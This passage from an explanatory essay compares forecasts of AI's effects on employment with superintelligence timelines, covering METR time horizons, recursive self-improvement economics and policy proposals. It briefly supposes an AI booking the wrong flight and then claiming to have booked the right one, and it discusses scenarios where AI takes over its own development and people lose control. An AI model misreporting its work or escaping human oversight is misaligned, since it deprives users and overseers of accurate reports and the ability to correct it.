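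The interviewees also described 100 internal tools they had built with AI, 80 of which automated something people used to do by hand. A firm can thus automate many tasks while eliminating hardly any jobs. The interviews are weak evidence of how common this is, because the companies are all paying customers of Anthropic and nobody can check how many people they would have hired without AI. But the interviews are consistent with the payroll data on hiring, and with Narayanan's view of reorganisation, since the most valuable uses often required companies to change people's roles. Narayanan points out that factory owners took 40 years to rearrange their buildings around electric power.

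Anthropic's hiring has changed in the same direction. According to Business Today, junior positions fell from 27 to 9 per cent of its technical hires. Wilmers and colleagues found that Anthropic's hiring managers now put more weight on autonomy and judgement and less on technical expertise. A company that sells AI has unusual reasons to rely on it, so Anthropic's hiring is better evidence of what is possible than of what most employers will do.

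In a survey for the Economic Index, over a third of Claude users put the chance of a junior colleague losing their job within a year above 60 per cent. They seem right to worry about junior workers, but payroll data so far suggest that young people are more at risk of not getting a job than of losing one.

### Cowen's forecast and the payroll data

The payroll data are a better test of Cowen's forecast than the general fall in young people's wages that he cited in 2013, because they compare jobs exposed to AI with less exposed ones. They support his general idea that machines would help some workers and replace others, but not his expectation that those who work well with machines would be the ones helped. Employers now hire people in their early twenties less often for exposed jobs, although these workers are unlikely to be worse with AI than people in their forties.

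Pay also hasn't split in the way Cowen predicted. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that base salaries changed at about the same rate in more and less exposed jobs, for workers of all ages. Their data leave out bonuses and shares, which matter most in well-paid exposed occupations, and wages often respond slowly. An occupation's average salary also doesn't include young people who couldn't get a job in it. Some of them may have found work elsewhere, as Cowen's account of displaced workers would suggest. Young people's employment grew in less exposed occupations, though not quite enough to make up for the decline in exposed ones.

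The fall in hiring can be consistent with the experiments in which beginners gained most from AI. Most of those experiments only compared beginners with and without AI, while an employer compares a beginner using AI with AI alone. For example, a law partner who used to give first drafts to a new associate can now get them directly from the AI. The associate would write a much better draft with AI than before, but the partner will hire the associate only if the associate adds something to the AI's draft.

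Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that AI replaces knowledge people can get from books and complements knowledge they get from practice. Employment of mid-career and senior workers did grow faster in occupations that rely on practical experience, even after adjustment for education. If this explanation is right, employers are cutting back on the jobs that give people the experience employers still want to pay for. Each firm can save money by leaving the training to others. If most firms do so, experienced people will be even scarcer in twenty years and, by Cowen's reasoning, better paid, unless AI can do their part of the work by then.

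## What each view tells forecasters to measure

Payroll records show whom employers hire now, but not whether AI will be able to do experienced people's work in twenty years. To forecast that, forecasters who take the augmentation view will ask how fast firms adopt AI, which tasks they hand over to it, what happens to wages, and how long organisations need to change. Those who worry about superintelligence will ask how fast AI's capabilities are growing and whether AI has begun to speed up its own development.

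### Two forecasts from April 2025

Two widely read forecasts came out in April 2025, one for each set of questions. One of them, *AI as Normal Technology* by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, compared AI to electricity and the internet, which changed the world over decades. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan divides the process into four stages. In software, developers first build a more capable model, and then products that use it, such as coding agents. Early adopters then learn which ways of working with these products produce sound software. In the last stage, adaptation, the industry reorganises itself, and companies might, for example, stop buying software and produce their own. He thinks this stage takes decades and has not really started, even in software.

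A forecaster who accepts this scheme needs to forecast each stage separately, and a better model mainly changes the first forecast. Narayanan expects AI to transform the economy over a couple of decades even if models stop improving, because people will gradually remove the obstacles to using existing models. These obstacles include regulations, and professional knowledge that nobody has written down in a form a model can use.

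*AI 2027*, by Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and colleagues at the AI Futures Project, is a scenario about a fictional company called OpenBrain. The company focuses on AI that can speed up AI research, and it uses each system to build the next. During 2027, it goes from fully automated coding to superintelligence. Hospitals and law firms could be slow to adopt AI without delaying this much, because OpenBrain's progress depends mainly on using AI in its own research.

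A scenario as detailed as AI 2027 is unlikely to come true in every respect. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), a podcast interview, Lifland said the team wanted it to be as plausible as that level of detail allowed. Its timeline was close to Kokotajlo's median forecast when they began writing. By publication, his median for the arrival of very powerful AI had moved to 2028, while Lifland and their colleague Thomas Larsen each had a median of 2031.

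Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, argue that disputes like this one are less about the technology than about how people think technological change happens. Narayanan and Kapoor do reason largely from the history of earlier inventions, while *AI 2027* describes a process with no close precedent. But the two sides also disagree about how much AI speeds up AI research, which forecasters can measure.

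### What both groups expect before 2030

Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, a joint statement from November 2025, grew out of a workshop where members of both groups looked for strong disagreements about the near future and found none. They agreed that AI would be a normal technology until "strong AGI" arrived, meaning AI that can do virtually everything top humans can, just as well but faster and cheaper. They also agreed that if companies developed and deployed strong AGI within the next decade, the result would not be normal at all.

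Both groups thought that AI might match or beat human experts on all of the day's main benchmarks (standard tests of AI) by 2027 or 2028. But none of them would be very surprised if AI still could not reliably book a flight to Paris on an ordinary website at the end of 2029. A human travel agent might choose an inconvenient flight but wouldn't accidentally book one to London. Both groups thought an AI system might do that and then claim to have booked the right flight.

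High benchmark scores therefore can't show which of the two forecasts is right. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* similarly points out that individual forecasters can expect the same scores but very different dates for human-level AI, because they disagree about how much the scores mean.

Kokotajlo, Lifland and Larsen expect progress to accelerate dramatically once AI fully automates AI research. Narayanan and Kapoor expect a shortage of real-world data and other obstacles outside the laboratory to hold it back, and they expect people to outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least another 50 years. They concede that their whole thesis is more likely to be wrong if AI learns to improve itself. On the other side, the AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes both that advanced AI would spread slowly and that strict speed limits apply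 to AI progress.

### How *AI 2027* has held up

AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026) compared the scenario with what had happened by early 2026. Some of the results were:

| | Scenario | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, a coding test, in mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| Leading company's annualised revenue | $18 billion | about $20 billion |
| Leading company worth $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
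| Leading company's advantage over rivals | 3–9 months | 0–2 months |

Lifland and his colleagues estimated that overall progress was running at about 65 per cent of the scenario's pace. The score depends on how the graders group the predictions, as it did with Kurzweil's. Seven of the 15 numerical predictions concerned computing power, so the team averaged by category to keep these from dominating the score. Counting each prediction equally gives an average of 75 per cent.

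In August 2026 the AI Futures Project raised its estimate to between 70 and 90 per cent of the scenario's pace. It calculated that at 75 per cent, an "automated coder" would arrive in mid-2027. Its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) defines this as the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for their work. The scenario was less accurate about politics. It had China merging its AI projects by mid-2026, which apparently hasn't happened.

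These are good results for such a specific forecast, even allowing for the forecasters having graded their own work. But they mostly concern the part of the forecast that both camps agree on. The grades for 2025 and early 2026 can't show whether automated research will then produce superintelligence within a year.

### How long a task can AI complete?

Both AI 2027's forecasters and their critics need a measure of capability on which AI systems don't reach the top score as quickly as they do on ordinary tests. METR's time horizon expresses ability as a length of human working time. METR gives AI systems tasks, mostly in software, and estimates how long each would take a skilled person. It then fits a curve showing how a system's chance of success falls as tasks get longer. The system's time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50 per cent. A system with a two-hour horizon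 may take only minutes to finish a task that would take a skilled person two hours.

| AI system | Release or evaluation | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours 34 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | March 2026 | at least 16 hours |

The first two values come from METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026). A correction in March lowered the values for recent models by up to 20 per cent. The figure for Mythos Preview is only a lower limit, because METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its present tasks. To find where a system starts to fail, METR needs enough tasks that are too hard for that system, and few are left. The Opus 4.6 figure is the last one clearly within the reliable range, so the chart can't show how much better the systems released since March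 are.

The rate of growth is also uncertain. The horizon doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025. METR's January figures put the doubling time since 2024 at 89 days, while later estimates by Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute are closer to four months.

Suppose the horizon was exactly 16 hours in March 2026, and a forecaster wants to know when it will reach a working month of 167 hours. That is about 10.4 times as long, or about 3.4 doublings. At four months per doubling, this would take roughly 14 months, until the spring of 2027. At seven months per doubling, it would take about 24 months, until early 2028. The two dates are less than a year apart, so the result depends more on whether the trend continues than on which rate is right.

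Trends do not always continue. Fisher and Severini recall that in 1904 the historian Henry Adams extrapolated from the growth of coal mining, and that he later predicted progress would become "a straight line to infinity" by 2025.

Even a system with a horizon of a month would fail half of month-long tasks, so it wouldn't have automated month-long jobs. Suppose a task takes a person 16 hours, AI gets it right half the time, and checking its work takes four hours. If the person redoes every failed task from scratch, the average time is 4 + ½ × 16 = 12 hours, which saves a quarter of the work. If checking takes eight hours, AI saves nothing. With a success rate of 95 per cent and a four-hour check, the average falls to 4.8 hours, but the employer still needs someone able to check the work.

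Forecasters also need to know which tasks a system fails. Narayanan points out that 70 per cent accuracy can describe a system that always succeeds on seven tasks out of ten, or one that has a 30 per cent chance of failing on any task. A firm could safely automate seven of the ten tasks with the first system, but none with the second. Like the experiments with human-AI teams, METR's tests leave out the work of choosing the task and deciding what counts as success. The horizon is useful for measuring growth in capability, but forecasters still need the data on adoption and hiring to predict employment.

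### Is AI speeding up AI research?

The two forecasts should diverge first on software work inside AI companies. In September 2026, Anthropic published an index of how much of its AI research and development Claude "leads" under human supervision. The share rose from under 1 per cent in February to 26 per cent in August. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings, so outsiders can't easily check them. The company also reported finding no sustained twofold acceleration in AI progress.

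These two results are compatible. If Claude did 26 per cent of the work instantly and everything else took as long as before, the whole would take 74 per cent of the original time, a speedup of only 1.35 times. To double the speed, Claude would have to do half of the work instantly. The actual gain could be smaller, because supervision takes time, or larger, because researchers can run projects they would never have started without Claude.

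A speed-up also matters much more if it feeds on itself. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, ask when AI progress would keep accelerating without any growth in the number of researchers or the supply of computing power. Better AI helps researchers find more efficient algorithms, and more efficient algorithms produce better AI. But new ideas also become harder to find, which is the same contest between effort and difficulty as in Bostrom's equation. The economists express the condition as a product of three quantities:

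return to research × effect of better AI on research effort × effect of better algorithms on AI > 1

They estimate the first as 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both been roughly tripling every year. For the third, they measure AI's ability on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one scale. Doubling algorithmic efficiency raises the ECI by about 4.5 points, so the loop sustains itself only if 4.5 extra points roughly double research productivity, a gain of about 15 per cent per point.

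The second quantity is the hardest to estimate. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025. At that time, there was no clear evidence that AI made engineers faster. In a later survey, Anthropic's staff estimated that Claude had made them four times as productive. That is a gain of about 9 per cent per point, compounded over 16 points. At that rate, 4.5 points raise productivity by just under 50 per cent, so each round of improvement is smaller than the one before.

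The true figure for this period is probably below 9 per cent, because Cunningham and colleagues consider the fourfold estimate very likely too high, and faster engineers don't make experiments run faster. But 9 per cent is an average, and AI became steadily more useful to researchers over the period, so the latest models may be closer to the threshold. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power used to run AI for coding had grown 100-fold in six months. In a note for METR (2026), two of the economists called their calibration very loose and wrote that they could not rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

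Anthropic's failure to find a twofold acceleration doesn't rule one out either. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) describes the feedback with a number like the one epidemiologists use for infections. If the number is above 1, improvements grow from one development cycle to the next, and if it is below 1, they fade. With a value of 1.1, a gain of 10 units is followed by gains of 11 and then 12.1, which an observer could easily miss among the ups and downs of ordinary progress. Progress can also be very fast with a value below 1 while companies keep buying more computers.

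An acceleration might also stop early. Suppose training a model involves two processes that each cost $50 million, and AI makes one of them ten times cheaper. The total falls from $100 million to $55 million, but further improvements to that process can never bring the total below $50 million. Cunningham and colleagues call this temporary acceleration a growth spurt. They think AI is more likely in the near term to improve quickly at tasks with answers that are easy to check, such as coding and mathematics, than at everything the economy needs. Both camps could then claim to be right for a while, because AI research would speed up, as *AI 2027* predicts, while most workplaces would still change slowly.

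METR has tried to measure AI's contribution to research more directly. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes a test based on a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. Contestants had made training 33 times faster in 82 steps. METR estimated that each further 1 per cent had taken about 16 hours of human work, worth roughly $2,500. It then gave six AI models up to $10,000 each to improve on an already highly optimised version, and they made only small contributions. One contest can't represent AI research as a whole, but the test measures what a system achieves for its cost, which staff surveys and counts of lines of code can't.

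Anthropic warns in *When AI builds itself* that AI able to build its own successors could raise the risk that people lose control. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code*, Anthropic considers three scenarios: progress stalls, AI makes researchers far more productive while people keep setting the direction, or AI takes over all of its own development. Anthropic places itself in the second scenario, which is close to the augmentation view, except that a company of 100 people might do the work of 10,000 or more.

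### Newman's "intermediate superintelligence"

Steve Newman, a software engineer, uses "intermediate" differently from Searle. In Second Thoughts' *Intermediate Superintelligence*, he uses it for the point at which AI begins to modestly exceed people at almost all economically meaningful tasks, especially AI research, so his stage starts about where Searle's ends. He thinks this stage deserves attention because we must learn to manage AI smarter than we are by the time it arrives, and because researchers will do much of the important safety work during it, with systems powerful enough for the problems to actually occur.

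Newman expects small differences in ability to have large effects on complicated projects. A programmer whose plan has twice as many steps as necessary, and who takes twice as long over each, needs four times as long. Each further level of planning multiplies the disadvantage again. A somewhat better AI system might therefore do AI research far faster than people. But it would still have to wait for expensive training runs and experiments, and a million AIs as capable as Einstein working on one project would spend much of their time on routine work. Newman does not know whether superintelligent AI would be three times as productive as people at AI research or a thousand times.

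Newman expects this stage to last years, if not decades. In early 2026, Kokotajlo's median estimate of the time from fully automated coding to superintelligence was about one year, and Lifland's was about two. Newman's essay is undated, but the newest model it mentions is GPT-4, and he wrote that computers couldn't yet come close to a competent human at software engineering. This is no longer true of much ordinary programming. His reasons for expecting a long stage remain more plausible, because the supply of computing power and the time experiments take still limit research.

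### What date, and for what?

Forecasters' dates for advanced AI range from 2028 to the second half of the century. The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) surveys a panel of experts and a group of superforecasters, people with unusually good records of prediction. Metaculus, a website where anyone can forecast, has questions on two versions of general AI. Dates in the table are medians unless marked otherwise.

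| Forecaster | What has to happen | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo, April 2026 | An AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than its AI | mid-2028 |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | One system passes a set of tests that includes a Turing test, school mathematics and an old video game | August 2028 |
| Clark, May 2026 | AI could build its own successor without people | 60% chance by the end of 2028 |
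| Kokotajlo, Larsen and Lifland, November 2025 | Strong AGI | 2030, 2033 and 2035 |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | One system passes a harder set, including a two-hour Turing test and assembling a model car | October 2032 |
| FRI superforecasters, spring 2026 | AI beats the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation | 2047 |
| FRI experts, spring 2026 | The same | 2050 |

Some of this spread comes from the definitions. Software development is only one of the occupations FRI's definition covers, and a robot that can assemble a model car needs skills that no office job requires. The two Metaculus dates are four years apart, although both questions concern "general" AI.

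Different definitions can't explain the rest of the gap. Strong AGI is at least as demanding as FRI's version, since it has to match top humans rather than the 90th percentile, yet Kokotajlo, Larsen and Lifland expect it 12 to 20 years sooner than the FRI groups expect theirs. The FRI dates are also conditional on AGI arriving before 2100, which the panel thinks is 80 per cent likely, so the panel's unconditional median would be later still.

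FRI has said that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating progress. This is a reason to move the experts' dates earlier, but not all the way to 2030, because an expert who underestimates test scores can still be right about how long the remaining obstacles will last. METR asked about the feedback more directly in an August 2025 survey, which Cunningham and colleagues cite. Experts gave a 20 per cent chance, and superforecasters an 8 per cent chance, that the growth rate of effective compute (computing power adjusted for better algorithms) would triple by 2029.

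The earlier dates also depend on uncertain assumptions. The August update from the AI Futures Project assumes that the extra productivity coders get from AI grows exponentially. Kokotajlo estimates that AI has doubled coders' speed so far, that the gain doubles every five months, and that an automated coder corresponds to a 20-fold speed-up. The gain, which is the speed-up minus one, would then take 4.2 doublings, or about 21 months, to grow from 1 to 19, giving a date in spring 2028. If AI has made coders only 1.2 times as fast, the gain has to grow from 0.2 to 19, which takes about 33 months.

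Two other methods, which use time horizons and company revenue, gave similar dates. This agreement is less reassuring because the same few people chose the parameters for all three methods, and they acknowledge that they may have unconsciously favoured their existing views. The forecasts also assume that companies go as fast as is technically feasible, so a delay caused by government restrictions would not show that the forecasters had misjudged the technology.

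### Are the best systems still intermediate?

AI's test scores rose fast in 2026. ARC-AGI-3 tests AI on small, unfamiliar games without instructions, all of which people can solve. According to the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, the best score was 0.5 per cent in March. In September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent with the foundation's standard supporting software and 99.9 per cent with software that uses features OpenAI designed. This gap supports Narayanan and Kapoor's distinction between a model and the product built around it. GPT-6 Astra also scored 97.6 per cent on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems. The best score on that tier was about 5 per cent in July 2025.

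To test AI agents on open-ended research, Narayanan's team has been giving them questions from papers that are finished but not yet public, so that researchers who have spent months on a question can judge the result. In one such test, reported in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues found that agents using Claude Opus 4.8 could do all the engineering, but the original researchers rejected both of the resulting papers. Two papers are a very small sample, and stronger models have come out since. In September, OpenAI announced that it had built an "automated research intern" that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled person a few days. But Help Net Security reported that people had to intervene in over half of its successful tasks of four to eight hours.

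The best systems of late 2026 are still intermediate by Searle's definition. They are useful across much of human work, but even the companies that build them can't yet do without people. The label now covers systems that outperform nearly everyone at some kinds of mathematics and still need help with an afternoon's research. You also can't tell from the label how long the stage will last. If the feedback in AI research stays weak, the stage could last for decades, and adoption and wages would be most useful to track. If the feedback crosses the threshold, AI could leave the intermediate stage in research first, and employment figures would be among the last measures to reflect it.

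## Attention and policy: what each view asks of governments

Governments have reason to watch both AI companies, where development could accelerate without showing up in employment figures, and the job market, where young people already struggle to get a first job. Searle's choice of which kind of AI to put first matters in practice only if attention to superintelligence leaves less for the AI that people already use.

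### Does superintelligence distract from present AI?

Kate Crawford, then a researcher at Microsoft, called superintelligence "a distraction from the very real problems with artificial intelligence today" (quoted in Baum 2016). A 2023 editorial in *Nature* made the same complaint and, as *Big bang, low bar* recounts, called fearful stories about existential risk unconstructive. An existential risk is one that threatens human extinction or something comparably bad.

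O'Shaughnessy (2023), in *How Hype Over AI Superintelligence Could Lead Policy Astray*, argued that politicians could in theory deal with both kinds of risk, but that focusing on superintelligence might distract them from present ones because their attention, money and political capital are limited. He cited the voluntary commitments that the White House had negotiated with leading AI companies. These applied only to future models more powerful than any then available, so the companies promised little about the reliability or economic effects of the products they were already selling. He also warned that treating AI as a security matter moves decisions to bodies such as the US National Security Council and the G7, where civil rights groups and less powerful countries have little say.

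The commitments show that rules for future systems can take the place of rules for present ones. But lobbying may explain this just as well as fear of superintelligence does. A company that doesn't want regulation now has a reason to offer rules for future systems, and it might have found another excuse if nobody feared superintelligence. Part of O'Shaughnessy's case is also weaker now, because he doubted that the pace of improvement would last and test scores have since risen a great deal. But his point about limited political capital doesn't depend on those doubts.

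Both AI's effects on workers and superintelligence gained political attention in 2026, which suggests that the two topics don't compete for a fixed amount of it. Brookings (2026) reports that AI's effects on workers were barely on the policy agenda until that year, especially at the federal level. Then public anxiety and an approaching election prompted many proposals, which it calls "a soup, not a plan". Presidents began discussing superintelligence the same year. Workers might have received even more attention otherwise, but politicians evidently gave AI time that they had previously spent on other things.

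### What scary headlines do to public concern

Hoes and Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested the distraction argument on the public in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025). They ran three online experiments with 10,800 participants between February and June 2024. The first had 3,000 Americans, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans.

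Three groups of participants each read five headlines with short introductions. One group read about AI as a threat to humanity's existence, another about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, and the third about AI's benefits. A control group read nothing. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that differences in writing style would not affect the answers. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years, and how large their impact would be.

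The existential headlines made people rate AI as more capable of causing existential risk, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. If the headlines also distracted people from immediate harms, ratings of those harms should have fallen.

| Experiment | Rating of immediate harms | Scale | Effect of existential headlines | Significant after correction? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
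| First | Capability | 1–5 | +0.18 | Yes |
| Second | Likelihood | 1–10 | +0.36 | No |
| Second | Impact | 1–10 | −0.42 | Narrowly not |
| Third | Capability | 1–5 | +0.12 | No |
| Third | Capability | 1–10 | +0.14 | No |
| Third | Likelihood | 1–10 | +0.07 | No |
| Third | Impact | 1–10 | +0.11 | No |

The correction matters because Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance. Even if none of the effects were real, about three or four of 69 tests would pass the usual 5 per cent threshold by chance. Only one of the seven results points towards distraction, and it didn't recur in the larger third experiment. Participants also thought immediate harms were more likely than existential ones, whichever headlines they had read. The University of Zurich quotes Gilardi as saying that public debate "shouldn't be 'either-or'".

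This is good evidence that a few alarming headlines don't make people forget about bias or job losses. It is much weaker evidence about the effects of years of news coverage, and weaker still about legislatures. Someone filling in a questionnaire can raise every rating at once, but a committee with 20 days for hearings that spends five on superintelligence has 15 left for everything else. Research money is also limited, and a few foundations and companies can redirect it without consulting the public. To test O'Shaughnessy's claim, researchers would have to track hearings, staff and grants over time.

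Public opinion may push politicians to focus on present harms. According to Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), campaigns about extinction have not produced lasting public engagement, while concern rises when people hear about closer harms such as lost jobs and damage to mental health. A politician who wants votes therefore has more reason to talk about jobs. People who worry about superintelligence can't count on public pressure for action, even if they are right about the danger.

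### Baum's case for the middle

Baum, of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, argued in 2016 that the two sides could share much of their work. Both would benefit if AI researchers cared more about what a system is for and less about capability for its own sake. Both need ways to stop a machine causing harm while it pursues another goal, such as a military drone that kills civilians while attacking terrorists, or a future superintelligence that attacks people to raise its profits from trading shares. He added that governments lacked people who understood AI well enough to write good policy on either intermediate-level AI or superintelligence.

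Baum (2018), in *Reconciliation Between Factions Focused on Near-Term and Long-Term Artificial Intelligence*, called the two sides "presentists" and "futurists". He proposed dividing them instead into "intellectualists", who develop AI for its intellectual interest, and "societalists", who want it to benefit society. This would put Crawford and Bostrom on the same side. The new division helps societalists choose allies, but not decide how to spend a limited budget.

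The old division also combines several disagreements. *Beyond Near- and Long-Term* (Prunkl and Whittlestone, 2020) separates it into four dimensions because a system's capability, for instance, is distinct from how far in the future its effects lie. In *We Don't Need Superintelligence for AI to be Transformational*, Eldred proposed studying how the AI of 2017 would affect society over 30 years as it became cheaper and easier to use, even without further breakthroughs. Such a study, which neither side was doing, combines present capabilities with distant effects. Narayanan expects something similar from today's AI.

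*Medium-Term Artificial Intelligence and Society* (Baum, 2020) proposes that medium-term AI matters to people who care about either the near term or the long term. Baum found some support for this, though parts of it remained unclear. Military and national security organisations, for example, already take an interest in long-term AI and will probably stay involved throughout the medium term. *Artificial Intelligence in Strategic Context* also describes a neglected stage in which AI transforms societies while remaining mostly under human control.

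This is nearly Searle's intermediate stage, but Baum gives a different reason for studying it. Searle wanted people to focus on intermediate AI instead of superintelligence, whereas Baum thinks that what happens with intermediate AI will affect what happens with superintelligence. If companies and armies get used to releasing systems they can't control, they may do the same with more powerful ones. A futurist could therefore accept Searle's advice to focus on intermediate AI but reject his reason for it.

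### Why firms might automate too much

Supporters of augmentation want governments to change what firms do with AI. The economist Erik Brynjolfsson, who worked on the customer support and payroll studies, made an influential case for this in *The Turing Trap* (Brynjolfsson, 2022), named after the Turing test. He argues that when machines imitate people closely enough to replace them, workers lose the power to bargain over wages and politics. A government could still share out the profits, but people who were no longer needed could do little if it later stopped. This argument supplies some of the politics that Searle found missing from Cowen's book.

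Brynjolfsson also thinks automation alone creates less wealth than people expect. He imagines the mythical inventor Daedalus automating every job in ancient Greece, including weaving tunics and bleeding the sick. The Greeks would have had plenty of leisure but no modern medicine. Most of the value created since then has come from new goods and services.

He blames the excess of automation on three groups. Researchers like copying human abilities because they already know that the task is possible. Managers find it easier to swap a machine for a worker than to redesign a business. And American tax law places a heavier burden on labour than on equipment. Suppose a task would cost a firm 100 in wages before tax, software that does the same task costs 110, and the government adds 25 per cent to the cost of labour and 5 per cent to the cost of software:

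| | Cost before tax | With unequal taxes | With 15 per cent on both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worker | 100 | 125 | 115 |
| Software | 110 | 115.50 | 126.50 |

The worker is cheaper than the software before tax, but the firm buys the software because the worker is taxed more. If the taxes were equal, the firm would keep the worker. The government wouldn't need to decide whether the software augments or automates work, because the firm would compare the prices.

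But equal taxes change the firm's choice only while the software costs between 100 and about 119 before tax. Below 100, the firm chooses the software either way. If the software's price falls by 5 per cent a year, the reform keeps the worker in the job for a little over three extra years, but if the price halves every year, the worker gains only about three months. So equal taxes would remove a distortion but offer little protection against a technology that quickly gets cheaper. Raising the tax on software would also make it more expensive for firms that use it to help their workers. Cutting taxes on labour avoids that problem but reduces public revenue.

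Brynjolfsson also wants governments to provide or subsidise training, because firms tend to leave it to other firms when the workers they train may move to a competitor. The fall in hiring of beginners makes this proposal more urgent.

### Pro-worker AI and the government as customer

Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson (2026), in *Building pro-worker artificial intelligence*, go further and want governments to encourage particular uses of AI. They call a technology pro-worker if it makes human skills and expertise more valuable by expanding what workers can do. Two of their three imaginary tools for aircraft maintenance illustrate this. One makes a mechanic's training worthless by giving instructions so detailed that "any kid with a screwdriver" can follow them. The other makes that training more useful by analyzing the mechanic's photographs and notes, then suggesting which tests to run. An airline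 might buy either tool to keep its planes flying.

Acemoglu and his colleagues distinguish five kinds of technology. The first makes workers better at their existing tasks, the second makes machines better at theirs, and the third automates what people do. The fourth lets less expert people do work that used to require an expert, and the fifth creates new tasks, as computer networks did for electricians. They consider only the fifth kind unambiguously pro-worker. The others can lower some workers' pay even when they raise output, like the scanner that let a shop manage with fewer cashiers.

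Acemoglu and his colleagues also explain why a firm might choose a technology that makes the economy poorer. Suppose a product brings in 100, of which skilled workers get 40 because the firm can't do without them, and the owners get 60. A machine that makes the workers replaceable reduces the total to 90 but lets the owners cut the workers' pay to 20. The owners then get 70, so they prefer the machine. The researchers cite evidence that firms aim automation at workers who earn more than they could elsewhere.

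Acemoglu and his colleagues make nine policy proposals, including equal taxes, stronger competition law and prizes for useful inventions. The most distinctive is to use the government's power as a customer. Public insurance pays for 43 per cent of American healthcare, and public money covers 92 per cent of spending on primary and secondary schools. The government could decide, for example, that its insurance programmes will pay for care from nurse practitioners who use AI tools. Hospitals would then have a reason to buy tools that suit nurses, and developers a reason to make them. Acemoglu and his colleagues point out that payments and penalties under a 2009 law helped spread electronic records from about 10 per cent of American hospitals to almost all in less than a decade.

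That law shows that a large customer can make a technology spread quickly, but not that the customer can pick one that is good for workers. The nursing example is also a problem for the proposal, because a tool that lets nurses do some of a doctor's work belongs to the fourth kind, which Acemoglu and his colleagues consider mixed. They expect doctors to resist it, and they want to loosen the licensing rules that protect doctors from this competition. The change may be very good for nurses and patients, but it is not pro-worker for the doctors who would face more competition.

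### Can governments tell the two apart?

The economist Joshua Gans considers this confusion fatal. In *WTF is pro-Worker AI*, he points out that expertise is valuable partly because it is scarce. A tool that gives more people an ability makes that ability less scarce, so it won't necessarily raise the ability's price. Universal education similarly ended the advantage of the few who could read, yet nobody calls it anti-worker. *The Turing Transformation* (Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb, 2023) adds that automating one person's task can augment somebody else, so it matters whose tasks machines take over.

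In Noahpinion's *Why trying to "shape" AI innovation to protect workers*, the economics blogger Noah Smith doubts that anyone could make the necessary predictions. He asks readers to imagine an official in 1870 who knows that electricity, cars and telephones are coming and has to say which will raise wages. The official could foresee trouble for people who look after horses, but not how many people would work in car factories or what they would earn. As a recent example, Smith cites the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, who said that medical schools should stop training radiologists because AI would read scans better within five or perhaps ten years, but six years later there was a worldwide shortage of radiologists.

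Hinton's error shows that a correct forecast of a machine's abilities would not have been enough to predict radiologists' employment. Brynjolfsson notes that reading mammograms is one of 27 tasks on an official list of what radiologists do, and the others include comforting patients and planning care with other doctors. A forecaster would also need to know how many more scans hospitals would order if each became cheaper.

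*In Defense of the Turing Test and its Legacy* (2025) calls the distinction between automation and augmentation "conceptually vague, empirically undertested". AEI's *The Mirage of “Pro-Worker AI” via Public Policy* (2026) doubts that officials can steer a technology whose effects depend on millions of business decisions. Brynjolfsson himself concedes in a footnote that the distinction can be tricky in practice, and cites this as a reason to prefer broad taxes and training to rules about particular technologies.

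The objection is therefore strong against a panel that approves some kinds of AI research and discourages others, but much weaker against equal taxes. Purchasing falls in between, because a government can require a result without predicting the labour market. For example, a school authority could pay for software only if pupils learn more with the same number of teachers. The authority then couldn't use the software to cut staff, whatever happened to teachers elsewhere.

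Smith would rather prepare for several outcomes than choose one. He wants stronger unions and cash benefits that a government could expand quickly, and suggests a tax on profits that rises automatically if workers' share of national income falls too far. Kausik (2022), in *Income Inequality, Cause and Cure*, proposes that employers invest roughly 9 per cent of wages in a broad share fund for their workers, so that people gain from automation as owners. His estimates assume that shares keep growing by almost 9 per cent a year. The plan would do least for people who never get a job, because contributions depend on wages.

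Narayanan and Kapoor take a similar approach to safety. In *AI as Normal Technology*, they advocate resilience, which means improving society's ability to withstand harm and recover from it. For example, software companies can use AI to find security flaws before attackers do, which helps whether the attacker is a person or a machine. They oppose attempts to restrict powerful AI to a few companies, partly because everyone would then depend on those companies never making a serious mistake.

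Resilience has the advantage that governments can build much of it without knowing when human-level AI will arrive. But it works only for disasters that leave somebody able to recover. Bostrom fears that a superintelligence would allow no second attempt, in which case money spent on recovery would achieve nothing. Narayanan and Kapoor don't share that assumption, so the two sides disagree about policy because they disagree about what the worst case looks like.

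### Limits on the most capable systems

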